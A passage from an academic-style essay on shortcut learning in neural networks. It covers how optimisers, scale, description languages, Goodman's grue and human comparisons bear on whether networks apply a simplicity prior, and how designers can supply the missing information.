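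The margin explanation doesn't fit this experiment well. A classifier that combined all 50 cues would keep the examples much further from its decision boundary than one that used only the linear cue, yet Shah and colleagues emphasise that training found the classifier with the smaller margin. The two findings are compatible, because a large margin need not go with small weights in a network with several layers, but a single theory of margins does not explain both. Puli and colleagues object that a preference for straight boundaries describes only early training, and can't explain why a network never learns the more accurate cue later or why it favours one linear cue over another.

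### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, studied scale and similar properties under the name "availability". A cue's predictivity is how often it gives the right label. Its availability is whatever makes a network use the cue more than its predictivity justifies. Earlier research had systematically varied predictivity, and Hermann and colleagues built data in which they could vary predictivity and availability independently.

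Each example started with two hidden numbers, the intended ("core") cue and the shortcut. The sign of the core cue gave the right label 90% of the time. The researchers multiplied each number by its own fixed list of 100 values, scaled up one of the results, and added the two to make the input. They trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on 900 combinations of the two cues.

When two cues are both imperfect, the best possible classifier uses both, so some reliance on the shortcut is correct. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured "shortcut bias", which is the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's, and runs from −1 to 1. When the two cues were equally predictive, networks favoured the one with the larger scale. They could favour a shortcut 64 times larger in scale even when it was right only 85% of the time. In one plotted case, the bias was 0.53.

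This result is also hard to explain by description length. Multiplying a number by 64 changes the weight it needs by the same factor, and recording that factor takes only a few bits. But encoding the labels with a rule that is right 85% of the time takes about 0.14 more bits per label than with one that is right 90% of the time, or about 450 bits over 3,200 examples.

A theorem in the same paper indicates how the two properties trade off. Under several approximations, a very wide network with one hidden layer favours the cue with the larger value of scale multiplied by the distance between the two class averages. By that formula, a cue that is right 85% of the time would overtake one that is right 90% of the time if its scale were only about 24% larger.

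Hermann and colleagues found almost no bias in purely linear models, which seems to contradict the linear experiment by Puli and colleagues. The results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues used inputs that contained only the two cues, so a linear model had no noise with which to memorise exceptions. Puli and colleagues cite earlier work, which also found that a linear model learns a perfect cue when the inputs have no noise coordinates.

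Size in an image works much like scale. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on images containing a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape serving as a cue. The network favoured the shape with four times the area, even when its colour was the less predictive cue. They also trained it on birds against land and water backgrounds, where the bird gave the right label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on photographs where the bird and background did not match fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour each reduced the problem. Background colour may make a rule shorter, but it is difficult to see why a smaller bird should make a rule about birds much longer.

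### The optimiser's part

If the speed of learning matters, the choice of cue should depend on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that ordinary SGD can favour a shortcut in this way. In their task, the label is the XOR of two inputs, meaning it depends on whether they have the same sign, and neither input is informative without the other. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in most examples.

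At first, the weights on the shortcut and on the XOR pair can both grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a large head start because it is informative by itself. Once the network uses the shortcut to classify most examples confidently, those examples produce hardly any gradient, and the XOR weights almost stop growing. By the time SGD would have learned XOR without the shortcut present, the network's accuracy is close to 100% when the shortcut agrees with the label and close to zero when it doesn't.

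An MDL learner would have switched from the shortcut to XOR much sooner. In one simulation with 100 inputs, the shortcut was wrong 10% of the time. Naming one input and a sign takes about 8 bits, and naming a pair and a sign takes about 13, so once the shortcut's errors are counted, XOR gives the shorter total description after roughly a dozen examples. The network received 5,000 new examples at every step, and the shortcut still suppressed the XOR weights.

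The theorem applies only when exceptions become rarer as the number of inputs grows. When exceptions made up a larger, fixed share of the data, simulated networks later learned XOR but kept the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised network with one neuron, in which XOR always catches up with the shortcut eventually. By their formula, this takes four to five times as long when exceptions make up 1% of the data instead of 10%. Some failures of this kind might therefore disappear with enough training, but they would still be present when training usually stops.

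The choice of optimiser also affects which features a network uses. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared SGD with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. In one test, a coloured patch and a handwritten digit both indicated the label. After the researchers swapped the patch colours, a network trained with SGD scored 66.6% and one trained with Adam scored 86%. Another test used Shah and colleagues' joined digits and photographs, but with the digit matching the label only 95% of the time. Accuracy on the worst group was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, these figures rose to 71% and 85%. Both networks had therefore learned a good deal about the photographs but made little use of it.

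Vasudeva and colleagues conclude that Adam resists the bias towards simple cues better than SGD does. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that this depends on the data. The researchers added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that indicated the digit. They then trained the same network with SGD, Adam and Muon, a newer method that makes each update equally large in all its independent directions. When digit and pixel conflicted, the SGD network more often followed the digit and the Muon network more often followed the pixel. At its best point in training, the SGD network also recognised digits without the pixel better than the Adam and Muon networks did. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage over Muon. They saw a similar reversal when only 90% or 95% of the images contained the pixel.

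This experiment counts against the description-length account in a different way. Listing ten pixel positions in a 28-by-28 image takes about 96 bits, which is surely much less than any rule for recognising handwriting. Both cues fitted all the training data in the main version, so an MDL learner would have chosen the pixel. SGD favoured the digit instead, and this departure from MDL helped designers, who would usually want the digit. Making the pixel brighter also changed the outcome, although it did not shorten the pixel rule.

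In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) compared the same three types of optimiser on two more tasks. In one, the label was the majority vote of 17 signs, each measured with some noise, and a single stronger extra cue matched the label 90% of the time. In the other, the label depended on a pair of signs, and the extra cue matched the label about 65% of the time. The table shows accuracy on test examples where the extra cue pointed to the wrong label.

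| Task | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 17 signs | 35.7% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Pair of signs | 81.7% | 72.3% | 83.4% |

Muon relied most on the extra cue in the first task and least in the second, so reliance on shortcuts is not a fixed property of an optimiser. However, the low scores in the first task are not clear evidence of a failure by Occam's standard, because selecting the most accurate rule would favour using the cue. All three networks reached only about 80% accuracy without it, whereas their scores imply 90–92% accuracy with it on data like the training data.

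### Whether small weights and early learning count as simplicity

Defenders of the "correct application" reading can reply that these learners did prefer simple rules, but in a different sense of "simple". A rule can reasonably be called simple because its weights are small or because training finds it early. Dragutinović and colleagues, for instance, use "simplicity bias" to mean SGD's tendency to learn the strongest pattern in the data first and then add others one at a time.

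The reply has a sound mathematical basis. Suppose the prior on each weight is a bell curve centred on zero. Solutions with a smaller sum of squared weights then have higher prior probability, so the maximum-margin solution is roughly the one this prior favours among those that fit with a fixed margin. As Ebtekar and colleagues pointed out, any prior is a simplicity bias in some language. In the linear task, weights drawn at random from such a prior would typically give the shortcut ten times as much influence on the output as the intended cue, so the bias towards the shortcut is present before training begins.

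The reply doesn't have to be circular either. The ease of learning colour can explain why a network learned the colour rule only if someone can measure that ease before training. Earlier work cited by Hermann and colleagues came close to doing this. It found that when two image cues were equally predictive, networks usually came to represent the one that a linear classifier could more easily decode from the untrained network.

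But the kind of simplicity this reply relies on depends on units of measurement. Dividing the first column of the data by ten would remove the shortcut's advantage in scale, although the column would contain the same information and a rule that reads its sign would be exactly as long. It would be odd to say that this made the intended rule simpler. The usual arguments for Occam's razor give no reason to prefer hypotheses about large numbers to hypotheses about small ones.

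The reply also shifts the fault from the model to its prior. If the linear model correctly followed a small-weights prior, it met its own standard, but the complaint that the standard was wrong for the task becomes stronger. The rule it learned takes at least 227 bits in any language, barring an unlucky sample. If that was the shortest rule that fitted the data, the intended rule must have been at least as long in the same language. The reply therefore works only for a language in which "answer with the sign of the second number" takes 227 bits or more.

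## Simple in which language

Whether small weights count as simple, and whether colour is simpler than shape, depends on the language in which the rules are written. The running example used lengths of 20 bits for colour and 200 for shape without specifying a language. A theorem limits how much a rule's length can differ between two languages, but the limit is too loose to guarantee that colour stays the shorter rule.

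### The invariance theorem

Let K_A(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, or the length of its shortest program, in a language A. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The constant depends on the two languages but not on x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, where one constant limits the difference in shortest program length for every string. The theorem does not cover wasteful languages, such as one that accepts programs only as tally marks.

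Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) give a short proof in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* Any program in B also runs in A if an interpreter for B written in A comes before it, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the length of that interpreter. Likewise, K_B(x) is at most K_A(x) plus the length of an interpreter for A written in B. The same reasoning applies to rules, since a rule is a program that takes an image and outputs a label.

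They also quote Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the theorem's discoverers, who in 1965 expected the constant between "reasonable" languages to be "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". The complexity of *War and Peace* would then be practically the same in all of them. A few hundred bits hardly matter for a novel that takes millions to describe, but they exceed the gap between colour and shape, which is only 180 bits.

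The colour rule is certain to stay shorter in a new language only if the two interpreters together take fewer than 180 bits. Otherwise the theorem allows the colour rule to grow and the shape rule to shrink until the shape rule is shorter. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) gives interpreters for two very small languages, the lambda calculus and combinatory logic. An interpreter for combinatory logic written in the lambda calculus takes only 124 bits. That leaves fewer than 56 bits for an interpreter for the lambda calculus written in combinatory logic, which is almost certainly too few. Tromp's interpreter for the lambda calculus takes 210 bits even when written in the lambda calculus, the more concise of the two languages. Other pairs of languages need longer interpreters. In *Binary Lambda Calculus*, Tromp's interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with only eight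 instructions, takes 829 bits.

These are upper limits, and two languages might in practice agree closely about colour and shape. But *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build a language that reverses the complexity ranking of any two strings, and the method also works for rules. Suppose we put a 1 in front of every program in the original language and let a single 0 stand for the shape rule. The new language can still express everything the old one could by adding one bit to each program, but the shape rule now takes 1 bit and the colour rule takes 21.

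Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, extends the point to any finite set of hypotheses. For any ordering of the set, there is a language that ranks the hypotheses by simplicity in that order. Muhlstein also argues that no language is simplest in itself. Whichever language is used as the standard comes out simplest, because describing any other language in it requires an interpreter.

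Kolmogorov's word "reasonable" presumably excludes a language with the shape rule built in. But deciding which languages are reasonable requires some view about which rules are likely to be useful, and that view was supposed to come from a simplicity prior.

Muhlstein accepts another common reassurance, that data eventually outweigh the constant, for a learner that keeps observing the process it is predicting. But under full underdetermination, more images never reduce the advantage a language gives to colour or shape.

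### Green, grue, colour and shape

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar argument about ordinary words in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain time t, or blue and not examined before t. A thing doesn't have to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined before t is green, and therefore also grue. These observations seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first implies that emeralds not examined before t are green, and the second that they are blue.

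Goodman argues that a definition that mentions a time doesn't make "grue" artificial, because whether a definition has to mention a time depends on which words we start with. He defines "bleen" in the same way as "grue", with the colours exchanged. Someone who grew up with these two words would not need a time to define "grue", but would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen".

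Colour and shape have the same symmetry. We can number red, green and blue as 1, 2 and 3, and number triangle, square and ellipse the same way. An image's "offset" is then its colour number minus its shape number, plus 3 if the result is negative. Every training image has an offset of 0, while a blue triangle has an offset of 2. In a vocabulary of colours and offsets, shape is a compound idea (colour minus offset), whereas in a vocabulary of shapes and offsets, colour is the compound one.

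Colour is shorter to describe than shape in a code over pixels, but shape may well be shorter in a code over objects. In a file of pixels, a program can read an object's colour from any one of its pixels but has to compare many pixels to find its shape. A vector graphics file describes the same picture with an instruction such as "polygon" or "ellipse", followed by properties such as position, size and fill colour. A program can read the shape from the instruction's name but has to search the properties for the colour.

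Goodman's own solution relies on the history of the words. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and have hardly ever used "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. Entrenchment helps less in choosing between colour and shape, since people have long used both successfully, for example colour to predict whether fruit is ripe and shape to predict what a tool does.

Norton (2006), in *How the formal equivalence of grue and green defeats what is new*, objects to the symmetry itself. If nothing distinguishes two descriptions, they may be two notations for the same facts. In ordinary cases some facts do distinguish them, and an account of induction can use those facts. Norton concludes that Goodman's argument defeats only accounts that cannot use them, such as the bare advice to expect past patterns to continue. A network that starts from random weights and is trained only on coloured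 shapes is in much the same position, because it cannot learn, for instance, that manufacturers sell the same toy in several colours.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) accepts that vocabulary can matter but calls grue a "small-n effect" that matters less as learning problems become more complicated. A sufficiently expressive language can define green in terms of grue once and reuse the definition, so the length this adds does not grow with the hypothesis.

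This reply works well when the gap in length between two rules is large. Few changes of language would make a rule for recognising handwriting shorter than a list of ten pixel positions, unless the new language had handwriting recognition built in. But prior odds depend on the difference between two lengths, not their ratio. If two rules are each about a million bits long and differ by 180 bits, their order is as easy to reverse as that of colour and shape.

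### Changing the network's language

A network has a description language only in an extended sense, because it doesn't write its rule down. Its design, starting weights and training procedure make some rules easy to learn and others difficult, much as a description language makes some rules short and others long. Designers can change all three.

The stars and moons from Geirhos and colleagues are a simple example. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every pixel, so it can separate the stars from the moons by location, using positive weights at the top right and bottom left and negative weights in the other two corners. A convolutional network that averages its filters' results over the whole image gives the same output wherever the star is, apart from effects at the edges. No choice of weights can then produce the location rule, which had a very short description in the fully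 connected network. In the terms of *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the two networks differ in expressive power, not just in vocabulary. However, many convolutional networks end in a layer with separate weights for each position, and these can still use location.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, made a subtler change, altering only the activation function, which each unit in a network applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Earlier work had traced much of the simplicity bias to ReLU, so Teney and colleagues looked for replacements by training the activation function as well as the network.

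They described each candidate activation function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights while the function stayed fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the function so that the next network would do better on separate validation images. Once they had a good function, they kept it and trained a new network in the usual way.

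For the shortcut experiment, the researchers made images by joining a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In the training images, both halves matched the same label, one of ten. In one validation set only the digit matched the label, and in another only the photograph did. The researchers learned a separate activation function from each validation set and used each function in a fully connected network with 32 hidden units.

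With ReLU, the network relied entirely on the digit. When only the photograph matched the label, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. With the same training images, the activation function learned for photographs moved the network towards using the photograph, and the one learned for digits moved it towards using the digit.

Networks steered towards the photograph were still less accurate on photographs than a network trained on data in which only the photograph was informative. With enough further training, they went back to relying mainly on the digit, so the result depended on stopping early. The difference between the activation functions was clearer when the researchers also restricted the size of each layer's weights, and weaker when they replaced the photographs with pictures of house numbers.

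Teney and colleagues conclude that SGD does not make the preference for digits inevitable. The experiment supports this and is strong evidence that the order of two cues can depend on the network's language. But the outer loop learned which cue to favour from the validation images. Fifty 32-bit numbers can store 1,600 bits, more than enough to record a preference. So the experiment doesn't show that designers could have found the right activation function without images that separated the cues.

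Pretraining changes the language by changing the starting weights. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff describe conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which suits this case. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. For a pretrained network, y is everything the network can already compute.

Suppose a pretrained network computes 512 features of an image, one of which identifies the object's shape. A rule can select that feature in 9 bits, since 2⁹ is 512, and needs only a few more to match the shapes to the labels. The network learned to recognise shapes from pixels before fine-tuning began, so the rule doesn't have to describe how. If another feature gives the colour, the colour rule is the same length as the shape rule and loses its 180-bit advantage.

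Differences in pretraining could therefore explain why only some of the robot-control models tested by Gerigk and colleagues took the shortcut, although the experiment did not measure how simple either cue was for each model. But the benefit of pretraining may be temporary. Teney and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning can erase the influence of the starting weights, whereas it leaves the activation function unchanged.

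### Measures that disagree

Researchers in this field use "simple" for at least five quantities. Each can change while the rule's answers stay exactly the same.

| Measure | What it counts | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | Bits in the shortest program for the rule | The programming language |
| Parameter count | Weights in the smallest network that learns the rule | The network's design and training procedure |
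| Weight norm | The size of the weights needed for confident answers | The units of the inputs |
| Sample cost | Examples needed to learn the rule, or the bits of loss on the way | The starting weights, including any pretraining |
| Learning coefficient | How precisely the weights must be set | How the weights encode the rule, and the data distribution |

The measures with the best theory are not the most widely used. In *Cataloguing Priors in Theory and Practice*, Bricman (2022) observes that people who train networks very rarely calculate quantities such as VC dimension, but routinely penalize the size of the weights.

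A rule with a shorter program can need more examples to learn. For example, one rule checks whether an even number of 20 particular pixels are lit in a 28-by-28 image of random black and white dots. Specifying the pixels takes about 131 bits, and the counting takes little more. A program for recognising handwritten digits is surely longer. Yet a network can learn to recognise digits well from a few thousand examples, while ordinary training has practically no chance of finding the even-number rule. Knowing any 19 of the pixels doesn't help predict the answer without the twentieth, so training has no partial success to build on.

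The learning coefficient, λ, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. It measures how fast the range of acceptable weights shrinks as the permitted error gets smaller. Suppose a network has one weight, w, whose best value is 0. If the error is w², w must be within 0.01 of zero to keep the error below 0.0001. If the error is w⁴, w only has to be within 0.1. The coefficient is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. In a Bayesian learner, the penalty for complexity is approximately λ × ln n, where n is the number of examples, so settings where the weights can be less precise have an advantage.

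In many classical statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters that matter and agrees well with description length. λ generally doesn't equal half that number in neural networks, because their weights can interact or become redundant.

A program that sometimes misreads its own code shows how the two can differ. A symbol typically adds 1/2 to λ if misreading it once can spoil the answer, but at most 1/3 if the program still gives the right answer after any one misreading of it. A program can achieve this by doing its calculation three times and taking a majority vote.

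Suppose the plain program has 100 unprotected bits, and repeating the calculation and taking the vote requires 20 more unprotected bits. If the contributions add up, the plain program has a learning coefficient of 50, and the longer one has at most 100/3 + 10 ≈ 43. The program with error correction is therefore simpler by the learning coefficient, even though its description is longer. Bricman lists stability under small changes as a separate prior from simplicity, but by this measure stability is part of simplicity. Bricman also discusses a prior towards fast programs, which would favour the plain program because it does the calculation only once.

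None of this shows which program a network would learn. The learning coefficient describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and it is still uncertain how closely SGD resembles one for large networks.

### When the claim is empty

With so many measures and languages available, someone can always find a sense in which a network learned the simplest rule. The quickest way is to define simple rules as the ones networks tend to learn, which makes every shortcut a correct application of the simplicity prior by definition.

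If a rule's length is defined as −log₂ P, where P is the probability that the network learns it, then the network prefers simple rules by definition, even though the length can look like a measurement. Suppose a network learns the colour rule in 999 out of 1,000 training runs and the shape rule in the other one. Shape then has a length of about 10 bits and colour has almost none. If the network had learned shape 999 times instead, shape would have been the simpler rule, and the same would hold for a rule based on serial numbers. The claim that the network prefers simple rules therefore cannot explain why it preferred colour.

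To avoid this, researchers need to choose the measure before training the network on the ambiguous data, and calculate it without looking at which cue the network ends up using. The measure can still be based on networks, such as how many examples a network needs to learn each cue on its own. Experiments could then refute the claim that the network will use the cue that needs fewer examples when both are present.

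One correct prediction is not enough to validate a measure, however. Suppose a network relies on one of two cues, and a researcher tries five independent measures that each pick a cue at random. There is a 97% chance that at least one of them will pick the network's cue. Four cues can be ranked in 24 orders, and the chance that at least one of five random rankings matches the network's is still about 19%. A measure selected because it fits one experiment therefore needs testing on others, without further adjustment.

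Some of the evidence already meets this standard. Marty and colleagues measured the lengths of their rules before predicting when networks would switch cues. The description-length account could have failed in that experiment, and it did fail in the linear task of Puli and colleagues, so it is testable. The claim that ethnicity is a simple cue in photographs of faces does not meet the standard.

Teney and colleagues tested something close to this for activation functions in their transfer experiments. They learned a function for each of 22 algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition, and tried it on all the others. Accuracy averaged 54.0%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. A single function learned on all 22 tasks together reached 61.5%. The learned functions had evidently captured something the tasks share, rather than just the answer to one of them.

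Transfer between image datasets was much less consistent. The researchers trained networks to output an image's class number as a quantity, so a handwritten 7 should produce the value 7. An activation function learned on photographs of objects reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.7% to 57.6%, but slightly improved accuracy on pictures of clothing. So a language that suits one set of images can be a poor choice for another.

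The same work also suggests that a single scale of complexity will not be enough. Teney and colleagues measured how much a network's output varied along straight lines between training examples. On the house-number images, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions differed in accuracy at the same complexity, so the activation functions must also have changed something the measure does not capture. Their open problems include predicting, before any training, whether a network's design will suit a dataset.

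## Where the intended rule comes from

Either colour or shape can be the shorter rule, depending on the description language, but the language doesn't determine which rule the designers want. One could defend the network by arguing that the general solution is the one designers intend, not the simplest one. Whether that is true depends on what "intended" and "general" mean.

### Three meanings of "intended"

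The intended rule may be the one that uses whatever causes the label, the one people would follow to sort the same objects, or the one that matches how the designers would label new cases.

Suppose a toy factory makes small red triangles, medium green squares and large blue ellipses, and a colour sensor sends them to bins 1, 2 and 3. The designers photograph the toys, label each photograph with its bin, and train a network to replace the sensor. Colour causes the label, because a repainted toy would go to a different bin. People would probably sort the toys by shape. But each bin feeds a packing line with its own size of box, so the designers want the network to sort by size. The sensor would send a large red square to bin 1, people would probably put it in bin 2, and the designers would want it in bin 3.

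All three rules fit every photograph, and each gives an answer for any toy in these colours, shapes and sizes. None is more general than the others until someone says which new toys matter and what the right answers are.

Researchers are often vague about where the intended rule comes from. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examined 287 papers about spurious correlations. Statisticians define these as correlations that aren't causal, but only 12 of the papers relied on causation. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that a correlation fails to hold in new data, but researchers rarely said which new data they meant. In another 53 papers, the objection was that a person would not use the correlation.

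Designers may even want a non-causal cue. Bell and Wang give the example of large tides and bright nights, which tend to occur together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Brightness doesn't cause the tides, but a model that predicted tides from it might do fairly well, and that would be enough for anyone who needed only the predictions.

If designers decide which rule is intended, it is almost a tautology that they intend the general solution, since they also choose the cases a rule must generalise to. But the intended rule need not be the more complicated one. For example, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out in *Predicting is not Understanding* that favouring colour over shape would be sensible for recognising traffic signs.

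### People and networks on the same task

Most people would call shape the natural rule for the coloured shapes. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and networks the same artificial categories, which makes it possible to check whether people see something in the data that networks miss.

Each image showed a figure made of coloured patches, which formed five straight segments. Each of the five categories had its own shape, set by how the segments were arranged. Each category also had a second cue. Depending on the experiment, this was a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. In each experiment, 25 participants saw 300 training images for one second each, guessed the category of each image and then learned the right answer.

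In one version, the second cue was always right, but a fifth of the training images had scattered segments and therefore no shape. Someone who went only by shape could get about 84% of all the training images right, counting lucky guesses.

People relied on shape even when a patch, segment or size cue was also available. On scattered test figures, which kept only this second cue, they scored between 18% and 24%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. ResNet50, pretrained on photographs, relied almost entirely on the second cue. Pretraining it on stylised images that encourage the use of shape did not change this, even when the researchers froze every layer except the last.

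The shape rule leaves about 60 of the 300 image labels unexplained, and each takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits to record. If people chose rules by minimum description length (MDL), their preference for shape would therefore imply that the shape rule is at least 139 bits shorter, in the language people use to represent rules, than a rule about a patch or a segment.

However, limited memory probably accounts for part of the preference. In another experiment, the researchers removed the shapes. People learned to use the colour of the whole figure (98.7% correct) and, less reliably, the size of the patches (52.4%), but stayed at chance with the single segment and the single patch. The network learned all four cues. The researchers then told new participants which cue to use, showed them highlighted examples, and gave them more time and a larger bonus. They still could not use the patch or the segment.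 A pilot study had confirmed that people could see a single patch and remember its position, so Malhotra and colleagues suggest that participants struggled to keep track of which values went with which category.

The experiment with the colour of the whole figure is the best test of whether people can recover an intended rule from the training set alone. When both cues always predicted the right answer, 12 of the 25 participants relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. Whichever rule the experimenters had intended, about half the participants would have learned a shortcut. People agreed with one another in the other experiments because they shared the same preferences and limits, not because they could tell from the images that shape mattered. A network that relies on colour in the running example hasn't missed any evidence that a person would have found.

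The comparison between people and networks is uneven. The networks trained on 2,000 images until their errors stopped falling, while the participants had spent their lives among objects that shape helps to identify. Malhotra and colleagues also calculated that an ideal learner with no prior preference would learn both cues. In three of the four experiments with equally reliable cues, this learner gave the shape-based answer a probability of about 50% when the cues conflicted. So a learner that follows only the evidence would be undecided, unlike the people and the networks.

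### Supplying the missing information

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad use the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information a model needs to perform as desired. In the running example, 729 rules fit the training data, so a learner with no preference among them needs log₂ 729 ≈ 9.5 more bits to identify the intended one. Designers can supply these bits in several ways.

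| What the designers add | Rules that still fit | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| More images of the same three kinds | 729 | 0 |
| The label of a blue triangle | 243 | 1.6 |
| The labels of all six unseen kinds | 1 | 9.5 |
| White silhouettes in place of coloured shapes | 1 | 9.5 |
| The instruction "ignore colour" | 1 | 9.5 |

A learner that has already narrowed the choice to colour or shape needs only one more bit of information, which the label of a single blue triangle supplies. Eliminating more shortcuts takes more counterexamples. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), which deals with networks combined with logical rules, estimates that eliminating k shortcuts takes roughly k × log₂ k informative labels, or about 24 for eight shortcuts. If only one example in a hundred is informative, a learner would need about 2,400 randomly chosen labelled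 examples. Picking the example that eliminates the most shortcuts each time takes far fewer labels.

Silhouettes work because they reduce the nine kinds of image to three, and the training data already contain labels for all three. But the designers must know in advance that colour is irrelevant, and the network loses any help colour could have given. Isolating the contexts of recursive models is the same type of restriction.

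Data from several sources can also distinguish two cues. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images from one factory and 70% of those from another, while shape agrees in 80% of the images from each. If the factories supply equal numbers of images, both cues match the label 80% of the time overall. Recording which factory each image came from takes one bit per image and makes it possible to detect that only shape is equally reliable at both. The learner must also assume that the intended cue is the stable one, and the designers have to supply that assumption. If colour and shape always agree at both factories, knowing the factory doesn't help.

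The instruction "ignore colour" imposes the same constraint as the silhouettes, but only if the learner understands the words and acts on them. The instruction can be this short because the learner already knows what "colour" means from pretraining. In the earlier experiments, Gemma-4-12B nearly always followed a prompt that directed it to the printed word, while some of the robot-control models followed the camera view instead of their instructions. The learner must also be able to carry out the rule, and some people could not use the patch cue even after an explanation of it.

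Designers can also give reasons for the labels during training. In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), models trained on both labels and explanations kept to the suggested reasons when the researchers added spurious cues to the data. Separately trained models also gave consistent answers, whereas models trained only on labels needed large datasets to do so. We would expect this if the explanations supplied information that the labels lacked.

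### A prior against easy solutions

Designers who don't know which cue is the shortcut might still suspect that it is an easy one. Nikolay Dagaev and colleagues turn this suspicion into a training method in *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*. They distrust easy solutions because evolution took millions of years to solve the problems being solved, and engineers have worked on them for decades.

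They first train a small network, with a single convolutional layer of four filters followed by a classification layer. They then give each training image a weight of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the small network assigns to the correct label. An image with p = 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with p = 0.6 has a weight of 0.4. Finally, they train a large network on the same images and multiply each image's loss by its weight, so the large network learns mostly from images that the small one classified wrongly or with low confidence.

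To test this, the researchers took all 45 pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and added a shortcut to 30% of the training images. In one version, the shortcut was a line of three pixels in the corner, red for one class and blue for the other. In the other, it was a faint pattern of noise. After ordinary training, the large network did very well when the shortcut matched the class and poorly when the researchers swapped the shortcuts. After weighted training, its accuracy was similarly high with matching shortcuts, swapped shortcuts and no shortcuts.

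The method depended on the small network's limits. Its weights identified which images contained the coloured line with 91.5% accuracy. Weights from a large network were only 70.0% accurate, the same as guessing that no image contained the line, presumably because the large network had mastered images both with and without it.

The method needs some images without the shortcut. In the running example, colour predicts the label of every image, so the small network would learn to classify them all and give them similar weights. Because the method rescales the weights within each batch, training would proceed much as it would without them. The method therefore helps with partial underdetermination but does little when underdetermination is complete.

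The weighting also helped less with easy pairs of classes. For a pair such as frogs and ships, the small network may learn something real about the objects, and the weights then steer the large network away from it. For traffic signs, steering the network away from colour would steer it away from the intended rule. The weighting could also miss a complicated shortcut. A small network could not learn the hundred watermark patterns that Marty and colleagues used, so the weighting would not discourage that shortcut and might discourage simpler, genuine cues.

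Dagaev and colleagues also suggest that if a small network does almost as well as a large one, the data may contain a shortcut. On coloured digits, the small network scored 97.0% and the large one 99.9%. On ordinary digits without the colours, the scores were 90.8% and 99.6%, so a small network can also do well on a problem that has no such shortcut but is easy. To use this warning sign, someone has to decide beforehand how hard the problem should be.

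They still call Occam's razor sensible in general. Their prior adds a belief about one class of problems and, like the simplicity prior, works only where its assumptions are true.

### Should a learner notice the ambiguity?

One could object that a sound learner would not have to guess between colour and shape, because it would notice that the data support both. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) take this view in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, arguing that the training data give insufficient reason to prefer any one of the rules that fit, so a learner should spread its belief over all of them.

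By the no-free-lunch argument, there are always rules that fit the training data but disagree about a new image. A learner that took this approach literally, refusing to answer whenever fitting rules disagreed, would therefore answer only for images it had already seen. To be useful, it must consider only a short list of plausible rules, and choosing that list again requires a prior.

The simplest way to get such a list is to train the same network several times. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed in unusual settings, two copies disagreed on an average of 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same types of object.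 Disagreement between copies is evidence that the training data did not fully determine the rule the network learned.

Agreement between copies of a network is much weaker evidence that only one rule fits the training data, because the copies have the same biases. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) made collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. Each of the four predicted the label perfectly in training. When they trained 32 networks from different random starting points, every one relied exclusively on the handwritten digit. Someone who looked only at this agreement would have wrongly concluded that just one rule fit the data.

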